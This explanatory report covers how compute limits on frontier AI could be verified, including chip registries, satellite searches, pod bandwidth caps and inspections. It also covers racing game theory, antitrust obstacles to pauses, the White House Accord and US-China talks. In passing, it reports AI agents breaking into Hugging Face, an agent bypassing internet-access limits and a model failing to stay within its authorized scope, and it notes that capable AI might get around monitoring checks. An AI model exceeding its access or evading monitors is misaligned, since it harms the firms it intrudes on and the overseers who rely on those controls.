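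For chips already in use, Scher and Thiergart start with methods that need no new technology. Countries declare their AI data centers, and owners list their chips in a registry. Inspectors then visit, check the identity numbers of a random sample of chips, and install cameras and guarded gates so that no chip leaves unnoticed. The gates have a precedent in the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, which had rules for continuous monitoring as well as inspections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as ready to use, but notes that it takes a lot of labor and cannot be continuous.

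One objection is that companies have already sold millions of untracked chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to measure the problem. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. It matched only 15 percent to a particular facility, but it looked only for large facilities and relied on public sources. It attributed 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million chips to China as a whole. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the 4.5 million can be traced too, which would leave roughly a million chips missing.

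A million missing chips is far too many to ignore. But the number could not grow once inspectors tracked all new production, and the missing chips would matter less as newer ones outperformed them. Governments could also compel owners to declare their chips, which Epoch cannot do.

Governments could search for undeclared chips by looking for the buildings that house them. A data center with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. The researcher Joshua Clymer tested a program that searches satellite images for data centers. It found every one above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records have a similar limit, since a small site uses about as much power as many ordinary businesses. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10,000-chip figure comes from a single analysis. Intelligence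 agencies may do better, but even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might go undetected if a government actively concealed it.

MIRI's draft treaty allows at most 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, but satellites can reliably find only sites with about 10,000 or more, roughly 600 times that limit. For now, this gap is less serious than it seems, because 10,000 H100s running at half their top speed would take a little over three years to match the estimated compute used to train Grok 4.

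Servers in known places could also check a chip's location by sending it a signal and timing the reply, which puts a rough upper limit on its distance. Scher and Thiergart expect this to take two to four years. Each chip must hold a secret key that proves its identity, and nobody knows whether today's chips protect their keys well enough against a government that physically holds them. A faster option is to seal existing chips in a tamper-proof box with a small security processor, which might take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install.

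The United States may want some of these tools even without an agreement. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks on where exported chips are, who uses them and for what, all of which could be in place in about a year. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the same checks could help monitor a future agreement. But China would then have to trust a system that the United States had designed to enforce export controls.

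### What the chips are doing

Finding a chip does not reveal how its owner uses it, because training a model and running a finished one (inference) involve the same basic arithmetic and often the same hardware. Nuclear inspectors can take environmental samples and look for traces of forbidden material, but chips leave no such traces.

One solution is for each data center to keep a detailed log of its jobs, so that a verifier can re-run small segments and see whether the results match the log. This can confirm almost anything about a training run, including the model's design and its data. But the log contains some of the developer's most valuable secrets, so the verifier has to work in a data center that both countries trust not to leak them.

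Inspectors could also restrict the wiring between chips. A large training run links thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, whereas a few dozen to a few hundred chips can run a model for customers and send out little but text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data center into pods of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow connections to everything outside it. Inspectors could check this with visits and cameras, without seeing any code. The limit might block some permitted uses, such as generating video, and would become less effective if developers learned to train models with less communication between chips.

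Other equipment would record all the data entering and leaving a group of chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes making this record from outside the group, so that neither country has to trust the other's processors. The record would be raw evidence for later checks. A sealed security processor could also compare a chip's memory with the declared job or block work that a regulator has not licensed.

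Scher and Thiergart rate a verification method's readiness as "high" if they know of no major technical hurdle, and "medium" if it needs some innovation that fewer than 200 experts could probably supply in a year. Their time estimates cover both design and deployment.

| Method | What it checks | Readiness | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry, with inspectors counting chips | Location | High | Under 1 year |
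| Satellite images | Location | High | Under 1 year |
| Guarded gates at data centers | Location | High | Under 2 years |
| Chips located by signal timing | Location | High | 2–4 years |
| Slow connections between pods | Use | High | Under 1 year |
| Power and traffic readings compared with approved jobs | Use | High | Under 2 years |
| Re-running declared work | Use | Medium | 1–5 years |
| A data center both sides trust | Use | Medium | 1–6 years |
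| Sealed security processors | Location and use | Medium | 2–5 years |
| Interviews and whistleblower programs | People and projects | High | Under 1 year |

They describe these as quick, low-confidence estimates based on "very optimistic" assumptions. The estimates date from November 2024 and count from when governments commit to the work, so a method estimated to take two years isn't ready just because two years have passed. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) still says that checks on chip use need significant research and development.

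### A data center that says it only serves existing models

An operator might declare a site with 12,800 H100s and say it only runs existing models for customers there. An inspector would first check that the chips are there. If one in a hundred were missing, checking 300 at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing.

The operator has split the chips into 100 pods of 128. Suppose customers' text leaves each pod at one megabyte per second, and the inspector limits each pod's connection to that speed. To train a model with 70 billion parameters across several pods in the usual way, each pod would have to share about 140 gigabytes of adjustments to the model after every batch of data. That would take 39 hours per batch, and a large training run has many thousands of batches.

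A single pod could still do some training by itself. At half its top speed, it would reach the draft treaty's reporting threshold in about two days, the ceiling on further training of existing models in 18 days, and the ceiling on all training in six months. Slow connections are therefore strong evidence against a frontier-sized run but weak evidence against further training of an existing model.

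To learn more, the inspector would have to know how each pod spends its time. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the operator temporarily show its code while the inspector measures the power use and network traffic of each approved job. After that, the inspector would watch only the meters and ask to see code again if the readings changed. Researchers have identified computing jobs from such readings, but not when the operator was trying to fool them. Scher and Thiergart think readings without a trusted baseline would be fairly easy to falsify.

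The inspector would then add up the hours. In a year at half speed, the whole site could do about 2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is 200 times the treaty's ceiling. To prove from its records alone that nobody had exceeded the ceiling, the operator would have to account for 99.5 percent of the site's computing time. That would be hard, because the records may not match what the chips did. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, for example, so a training run that needs 10²⁵ operations in theory might use 1.5 × 10²⁵. The accounting is less critical when connections between pods are slow, because the pods cannot efficiently combine their spare hours into one large run.

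Even with all these measurements, the inspector would not know what the models were being asked to do. The readings from a model answering questions about sports look much like those from one answering questions about cybersecurity, and presumably much like those from one doing AI research. Telling them apart would require screening the requests and answers, probably with software. The inspector might also want proof that the model in use is the one the operator declared. Scher and Thiergart think a secure way to compare the two is one to four years away.

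Post-training is probably the biggest gap. Scher and Thiergart focused on large pre-training runs but expected that agreements might later have to cover other stages. Qian cites SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training now uses most of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute. Post-training also has a model attempt huge numbers of problems, which is harder to distinguish from ordinary service than pre-training is.

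### What researchers are doing

Checks on chips are least useful for enforcing restrictions on research, because experiments can be very small. Scher cites a study which found that around half of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were developed on the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips, and he knows of no way to reliably find every group of chips that small. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project to push the frontier would need more chips and be easier to detect.

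Many of the 28 methods in Scher's catalog deal with people and organizations. For finding secret projects, he has the most confidence in whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests financial rewards for reporting secret AI projects as well, and asylum for informants and their families. Informants would also need a way to report that their own government cannot monitor. This is probably harder to arrange in China than in the United States, so the program might give the United States less assurance than it gives China.

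The Chemical Weapons Convention offers two more precedents. Its inspectors may interview staff, and any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, which that member cannot refuse. No member has ever demanded one. The right may be too confrontational to use, but MIRI's draft goes to the other extreme by letting the United States and China block inspections of their own sites.

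Known companies are easier to supervise. Scher would station full-time auditors inside some of them, as the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. AI systems could read the companies' code and report only apparent violations, which would keep most secrets from human inspectors. But these systems would have to be competent and hard to trick, and inspectors would need proof that the systems had seen everything.

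Scher would also have inspectors check training runs on monitored chips for important new methods. This seems especially useful because a secret team that discovered a better method on a few chips would want a large cluster to exploit it, and most large clusters would be under inspection. The threat of prison would discourage many people from joining such a team. Scher guesses that a ban would cut frontier research to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative.

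These methods would lose much of their value if AI systems took over the research. An illegal project now needs chips and rare experts, who could reveal it. An automated project would need only chips and a copy of a capable model, so inspectors would have few people to interview. Partly for this reason, Scher thinks secret data centers are the hardest problem. He does see one advantage in automation, because closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people.

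### The conflict between inspection and secrecy

Many of the checks that governments could soon use require giving a rival access. An inspector who reads a developer's code could take home the methods that put the developer ahead, and the United States currently has more to lose from this. Scher and Thiergart think model weights and code could become as sensitive as the locations of nuclear weapons. A register of data centers would also identify targets for an attack, which matters under MIRI's draft because it allows members to bomb data centers.

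Governments can take simple precautions to limit the secrets that inspections expose. They could build AI data centers away from military bases and from computers used for other work, so that a visit reveals less. Inspectors who see code could live on site and have limited contact with home. If AI is advancing quickly, what they learn may be out of date within months or a couple of years.

Better technology would help more, ideally a machine that examines the secret material and reports only whether the operator followed the rules. But both countries would have to trust the machine, and either might suspect the other of planting a flaw somewhere in its long supply chain. Scher and Thiergart think it could take years of joint work to overcome that suspicion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a four-level scheme for AI audits whose top level is meant to catch active deception.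 The scheme's designers call its highest levels "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

Inspectors can weigh the uranium at a civilian nuclear reactor without learning much that is secret. Inspection conflicts more with secrecy in AI, because the forbidden activity is a calculation and the surest way to identify it is to examine the calculation itself.

If neither side trusts the monitoring, two options remain, according to *The Closing Window* (2026). Each country could let the other see all the work its chips are doing, or both could switch their chips off and let each other's inspectors confirm that no power reaches them. Scher and Thiergart think governments could be ready to verify a shutdown within a year. But a shutdown would end the AI services that people and businesses already use, so a government that might accept a cap on new training could easily refuse a shutdown.

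### When dangerous AI needs less compute

Any system that relies on counting chips gets weaker as algorithms improve. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first, because smaller sites are harder to distinguish from ordinary buildings and there are many more places to look. They expect the tracking of new chips and the monitoring of declared ones to hold up fairly well, though at a higher cost, because inspectors deal with each chip individually.

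Today, the hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need about three years to match the computation used to train Grok 4. If the computation needed for a given ability kept falling threefold each year, then after two years the same site could train an equally capable model in about four months. With the invented 10 percent monthly chance of detection, its chance of finishing undetected would rise from about 2 percent to about 66 percent.

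Restrictions on research would slow this down, but small experiments are the hardest activity for inspectors to detect, so the strongest checks would gradually come to depend on the weakest. More capable AI could also find new ways around the checks, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that their methods would withstand superintelligence.

They recommend starting early on the measures that will take longest, including sealed processors, a jointly trusted data center and a way to track existing chips. They think this work might also make an agreement more likely, and cite a study of the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as a precedent.

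## Why competition between developers is said to defeat restraint

Inspectors can only check an agreement that somebody has made. The companies that build frontier AI have a standard explanation for why they haven't made one among themselves:

1. The company that first builds a much better model wins most of the customers, investment and talent, and perhaps lasting power.
2. Caution takes time, so a cautious company falls behind.
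3. If one company slows down alone, its rivals build the dangerous system anyway.
4. No company can be sure that the others would slow down with it.
5. So every company keeps going, including those that would rather everyone slowed down.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, cites the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter as an example. The letter asked developers to pause large training runs for six months and drew tens of thousands of signatures, but no company paused. People often make the same argument about a treaty, with countries in place of companies.

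The argument shows only that restraint is hard for a company acting alone. Steps 3 and 4 are reasons to want an agreement with good checks. Whether competition would also defeat such an agreement depends on what each side would gain by breaking it, as a simple game can show.

### Two developers and one prize

Suppose two developers each decide whether to race or hold back. The numbers here are invented. Winning alone is worth 100, losing is worth 0, and sharing the market after both hold back is worth 60 each. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, worth 50 on average. Any racing, by one developer or both, brings a probability *p* of disaster, in which nobody collects a prize and everyone loses 100. If anyone races, a developer can therefore expect

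(1 − p) × prize − p × 100

At a 10 percent risk, a developer that races alone gets 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80. If both race, each gets 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = 35. A developer that holds back while its rival races wins nothing but still shares the risk, so it gets −10. At a 30 percent risk, the three payoffs are 40, 5 and −30.

| Risk of disaster | Own choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
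|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Hold back | 60 | −10 |
| 10% | Race | 80 | 35 |
| 30% | Hold back | 60 | −30 |
| 30% | Race | 40 | 5 |

When the risk is 10 percent, racing gives each developer a better result whatever the rival does. So both race and get 35 each, though each would have gotten 60 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) makes the same comparison.

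At a 30 percent risk, racing against a rival that holds back yields only 40, so holding back is better. But if the rival races, racing is still better, with a payoff of 5 rather than −30. Game theorists call this an assurance game because each developer wants to hold back if it can be sure the other will. With these payoffs, the dilemma becomes an assurance game once the risk passes 20 percent.

The two games call for different agreements. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer gains 20 by cheating on a rival that keeps its word, so a promise alone won't prevent cheating. One solution is to penalize cheating. Another is to detect it early enough for the rival to start racing too, which cuts the cheater's result from 80 to 35. If the chance of early detection is above 44 percent, a developer does better on average by keeping its word.

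In the assurance game, neither developer wants to break an agreement that the other keeps, so each only needs enough confidence that the other will keep it. At a 30 percent risk, holding back is the better choice if the rival is more than 64 percent likely to do the same. Regular visits and open records might provide that much confidence without any threat of punishment.

In practice, developers don't know the risk and disagree about it. Suppose one of two developers believes it is 10 percent and the other believes it is 30 percent. The first races regardless, and the second races because it expects the first to. So one developer confident that the risk is low is enough to start a race among worried ones. Evidence that persuaded that developer otherwise could do as much good as a new inspection method.

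The game also assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If a second racer did add danger, a worried developer might stay out even after its rival had started. But when one racer alone creates a 30 percent risk, the second would have to raise the total risk above 53 percent before staying out made sense. The game further assumes that developers choose only once. Real companies face the choice again with every new model and can respond to what the others did last time, which makes cooperation easier unless they expect one model to decide the race permanently.

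### "Racing to the Precipice"

Developers can also choose how many precautions to skip. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the AI first. That team succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

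A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with zero enmity doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All of them choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win. But it would also have won some of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

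s = µ / (e × n)

The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*, or zero if µ is at least *e* × *n*. A larger µ makes the race safer, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. Setting µ to 1 in Armstrong and colleagues' formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
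| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, because then only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

More surprisingly, the race is safest when nobody knows how capable any team is. When everyone knows, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions.

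This doesn't necessarily count against inspections, because the information in the model is about how capable rivals are, not how careful they are. The teams in the model also can't make a binding agreement. A monitor that reported only whether a company was following the rules, and not its progress, would avoid most of the problem. Scher and Thiergart want monitors of that kind for another reason, to protect secrets.

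The model is heavily simplified. It assumes that there is one prize, that caution always slows a team down, and that every team knows exactly how much danger it adds by cutting corners, so its percentages are not forecasts. Still, the real industry has several closely matched American companies and dozens more in China, and this is the kind of field where the model predicts the fewest precautions.

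### How company rivalry becomes an international problem

Anthropic's safety policy shows how rivals can shape a company's rules. In February 2026 the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

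That policy is close to the leader's formula in "Racing to the Precipice", where safety depends on the size of the lead. It makes some sense, because a company with no lead may achieve little by stopping. But if every developer had such a policy, nobody would pause in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

Four months later, in an essay on recursive self-improvement, the Anthropic Institute wrote that the company expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Felstead quotes its conditions for a credible pause, which include several well-funded laboratories "in multiple countries" stopping on the same terms. The parties would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

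Anthropic is thus behaving like a player in the assurance game. But the mention of several countries means its restraint may also depend on Chinese companies, and only governments could realistically arrange inspections of both American and Chinese companies. Either government may refuse to limit its own companies until the other does the same.

Investors add to the pressure, because a company that delays a model delays the income from it. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* lists directors' duties to investors among the legal risks for companies that agree to slow down. Anthropic recently became a listed company. Its shares rose 8 percent to $99 on the day in November when it announced a delay to its next model, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*.

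Some investors, however, may have bought Anthropic's shares because the same announcement said Claude was helping the company replace outside software with its own, rather than to reward its caution. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell as that passage drew attention. Investors at least did not punish Anthropic for the six-week delay.

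Companies also cite China when they advise governments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives three reasons against a pause: the benefits of AI, Amodei's belief that developers can build it safely, and the danger of authoritarian states building it first. He wants Washington to work with China on safety while keeping its export controls. He may well be sincere, but the controls also keep chips from Anthropic's Chinese competitors. A president who hears from the leading companies that stopping would hand AI to China has less reason to propose a limit on both countries.

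However, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have also lobbied Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they could slow down together.

Competition also makes companies secretive, which makes it harder for them to trust one another. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes the restricted computing clusters where Anthropic now trains and runs its most sensitive models. The company plans to move more research into similar clusters to protect its methods. This is a sensible protection against theft, including by China, but it leaves competitors and foreign governments with even less information for judging how careful the company is.

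Anthropic publishes safety research for others to adopt, but publishing a method doesn't prove that a company uses it. In the assurance game, a developer wants to be at least 64 percent confident that its rival will show restraint, and it can't get that confidence from what the rival publishes.

### What the developers did in 2026

Several developers did slow down in 2026, and two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, gave enough detail to compare:

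| When | Developer | What it held back | For how long | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models | Two weeks | The break-in at Hugging Face |
| Until August 28 | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until stricter controls were ready | The break-in and the risk of hacking |
| September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | Until it had more safeguards | An agent got around limits on internet access |
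| September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No date given | In tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope |
| November | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment; no incident |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describe OpenAI's August measures. The Press Trust of India reported the September pause in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), and Reuters covered the canceled release.

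These cases refute the strongest version of the argument, that no company can stop while its rivals continue. OpenAI stopped several times without waiting for its rivals, but each time because of trouble with its own systems. A company whose agents break into other firms' computers faces lawsuits, angry customers and government investigations, so a short pause can be good business even in a race. The first pause was also short. OpenAI restarted its largest run on August 28 and began rolling out GPT-6 Astra six days later.

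Anthropic's delay is a better test because no incident forced it. The company moved the start of pre-training from November to January. It may wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Dozens of technical employees have moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are following. Mathur writes that Amodei calls six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

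Anthropic postponed an early stage of training, though some headlines described this as a delayed release. Small-scale research continues. Pre-training is now a small part of total computing, so the delay may leave most of Anthropic's computing unaffected. The company had recently held the top score on Artificial Analysis' index. A six-week delay by a leader is roughly what Anthropic's February policy and the model's formula for the leader would predict.

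The public calls to slow down had less visible effect. On September 12, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI joined Amodei's call that day, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a variation of it.

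Ten days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which scored five points higher on Artificial Analysis' index than the models that had led earlier that month. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, with restricted access at first. The Chinese company Xiaomi released a new open-weight model in the same weeks.

None of this broke a promise, since Amodei had said that pacing does not mean stopping training or technical progress. Anthropic had presumably finished most of the work on Opus 5.5 before he wrote. But no company is known to have given up a release that autumn because its rivals had agreed to do the same, and this is what the prisoner's dilemma would predict.

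The U.S. government had more effect than the calls for restraint did. Fortune (2026) describes two months in which the Trump administration restricted frontier models with few rules and little transparency. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. So a government can override competition among its own companies, although restricting one model at a time is a poor way to do it.

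### Is the race an excuse?

Some critics think companies exaggerate the race. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, says AI companies don't need to coordinate to make their products safe. Mark Zuckerberg suggested an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

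They have a point about dangers that come from one company's carelessness. OpenAI could have contained its agents better in July regardless of what Anthropic or DeepSeek was doing. An intelligence explosion is different because a careful company could stop contributing to one and still face the result of someone else's work. When a company cites its rivals as a reason not to hold back, it is useful to ask which kind of danger is involved.

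Other critics suspect the companies' motives. *Anthropic Armageddon*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, argues that the rules Amodei wants would entrench Anthropic and weaken its competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a "ruse". The leading companies do have an incentive to seek a slowdown, since it benefits whoever is ahead when it starts, and that is a good reason to have someone else write the rules. But a company can profit from a rule against a real danger, so we can't tell from its motive whether the race is dangerous.

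Amodei thinks competition can make AI safer, and calls this a "race to the top". When a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

The main evidence for this is his own account, but a public example came in September. Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators. These are independent people who have about the same access as employees and check whether a company keeps its safety commitments. Altman promised to match him. By the end of the month, six companies had signed a White House document that includes outside evaluation.

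A company has to be near the front to have this kind of influence, but Amodei acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic pulls others into a race toward superintelligence as well as the race to the top. He also thinks Anthropic's own standards are far too low, so copying them would not be enough.

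Practices that delay developers only briefly seem to spread much more easily than those that delay them by months. Anthropic is now testing a rule to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve the next generation, so that human researchers have time to study it first. Mynavi News reports that the law Amodei proposes would require all frontier companies to wait 60 to 90 days, roughly five times as long. He describes the 14 days as a first step, so competition may not be the only reason for the difference.

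### What competitors may legally agree

If the companies signed a pact to slow down, they might be breaking American law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing benefits against harms, but they condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, without hearing any justification. Felstead warns that a joint pause could count as limiting output, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or sell products.

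Safety may not be an adequate defense against an antitrust claim. An association of engineers once argued before the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work, and the Court refused to accept that competition itself could be the problem. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward an agreement to reduce catastrophic risks to people outside it. But few company lawyers would want to risk years of litigation and triple damages to find out.

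The features that would make a pause trustworthy also make it legally riskier. A firm commitment, a duty to notify rivals and consequences for cheating all help to prove that there is an agreement. Felstead applies this to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous abilities and other developers pause work on similar models. The scheme has several versions, and the legal risk grows with the strength of the commitment:

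| Form of cooperation | Position under U.S. antitrust law |
|---|---|
| Sharing technical data on attacks, weaknesses and defenses | Probably safe if it leaves out prices, output and business plans |
| Joint safety testing | Often acceptable if narrow and reasonably necessary |
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
| Each company signs a separate contract with an auditor who can trigger pauses | Uncertain, but easier to defend |
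| Competitors formally agree to pause | High risk; a court might not even consider the safety benefits |
| A statute requires the pause | The problem largely disappears |

Federal antitrust officials have responded coolly to the companies' request for an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any laboratory with a specific concern and mentioned a 2014 statement that reassured companies about sharing cybersecurity information. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, which collects these remarks, points out that the statement doesn't settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

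The two agencies are revising their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). New guidance could make joint testing and the exchange of incident reports less risky. It could not stop private lawsuits, though a judge might find it persuasive. By September 21, nine days after Amodei's essay, a lawsuit had accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (now also called SpaceXAI) of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. The suit claims that this could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The accusation doesn't prove that there was an agreement, but it gives cautious lawyers another reason to advise competitors against working together.

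Antitrust law is therefore a serious obstacle to a private deal between companies but a much smaller one to a treaty, because American developers would not be conspiring if they obeyed a limit that Congress required.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies made four promises, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length:

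1. Monitor models during training and use for dangers such as hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons, and prevent them from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. Have an internal team check that these controls work.
3. Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check them too.
4. Have an independent committee of the board oversee the process and make sure that problems are fixed.

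The accord is voluntary and limits neither training nor the pace of development. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also doesn't set up a common auditor or a single way of testing. Two companies could therefore both pass their audits after very different checks. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarizes the terms as a call to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

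The accord may still do some good. Competitors can accept outside auditors more easily when they all do so at once, and the companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. If the audits are thorough and the results public, each company will learn whether the others' safeguards are real. But the accord doesn't change the payoff from racing, so a developer in the prisoner's dilemma could pass every audit and still want to build the next model as fast as possible.

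### A law for every American developer

The signers concede that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A law could go further than the accord because it could slow all American developers at once, so none would lose its place to another. Amodei now proposes a law with five elements, according to Mynavi News. Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it, using it internally or selling it. They would also submit to outside tests and accept embedded evaluators. The authorities could stop the training or use of models that failed safety standards suited to their abilities. The fifth element is the waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which the regulator could extend.

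Such a rule would deal directly with the race among American companies. It would also be easier to enforce than a treaty, since American inspectors would visit American companies under American law. The main difficulty is getting it passed. In June, Felstead saw no sign that Congress was about to require such pauses. The companies' support may not help much if legislators share Ferguson's suspicion that the companies want to shut out smaller competitors.

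Chinese developers, however, would not have to wait. If each wait delayed the next American model by the full 60 to 90 days, a seven-month American lead would be gone within three or four models. The actual delays would probably be shorter, because American companies could still do other research while they waited.

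## Rivalry between the two governments and what they have agreed

Neither a legal waiting period for American developers nor any rule Beijing imposed on its own companies would apply in the other country, so limiting both would require an agreement between the two governments. By early December 2026, the governments had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. According to the American side, they had also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions.

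### What Washington wants

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the American side in these talks. On November 20, the day after President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, CNBC asked Bessent how the United States could work with China to limit military AI and still win the AI race. He answered that these were two very different matters. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him as saying of the race, "We must stay ahead."

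Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" and said the best protection was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. If he is right, limiting American training would also limit American defense. But he also claimed that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models, which can't be literally true, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. In September, Bessent himself blamed OpenAI's management for the break-in, according to 信報財經新聞's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. He added that the laboratories could slow down whenever they liked. On that view, companies are responsible for their own carelessness, and correcting it doesn't require a treaty.

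Trump's statements are harder to reconcile. VOA, the U.S. government's international broadcaster, reports that in a speech at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on November 19, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. He also called AI almost completely good, with some bad elements that people have to watch. On the same trip, he said he and Xi agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day, at the White House, he announced "joint guardrails". He told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not at the cost of "trillions of dollars of value".

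One way to reconcile these remarks is that Trump objects to rules made by international bodies, and to any rule that slows the industry much, but accepts less burdensome ones that he arranges with Xi himself. That would leave room for a hotline or shared testing methods, but very little for a cap on training. However, he didn't say what the guardrails were, and his position changes. In September he had been reluctant to add any because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

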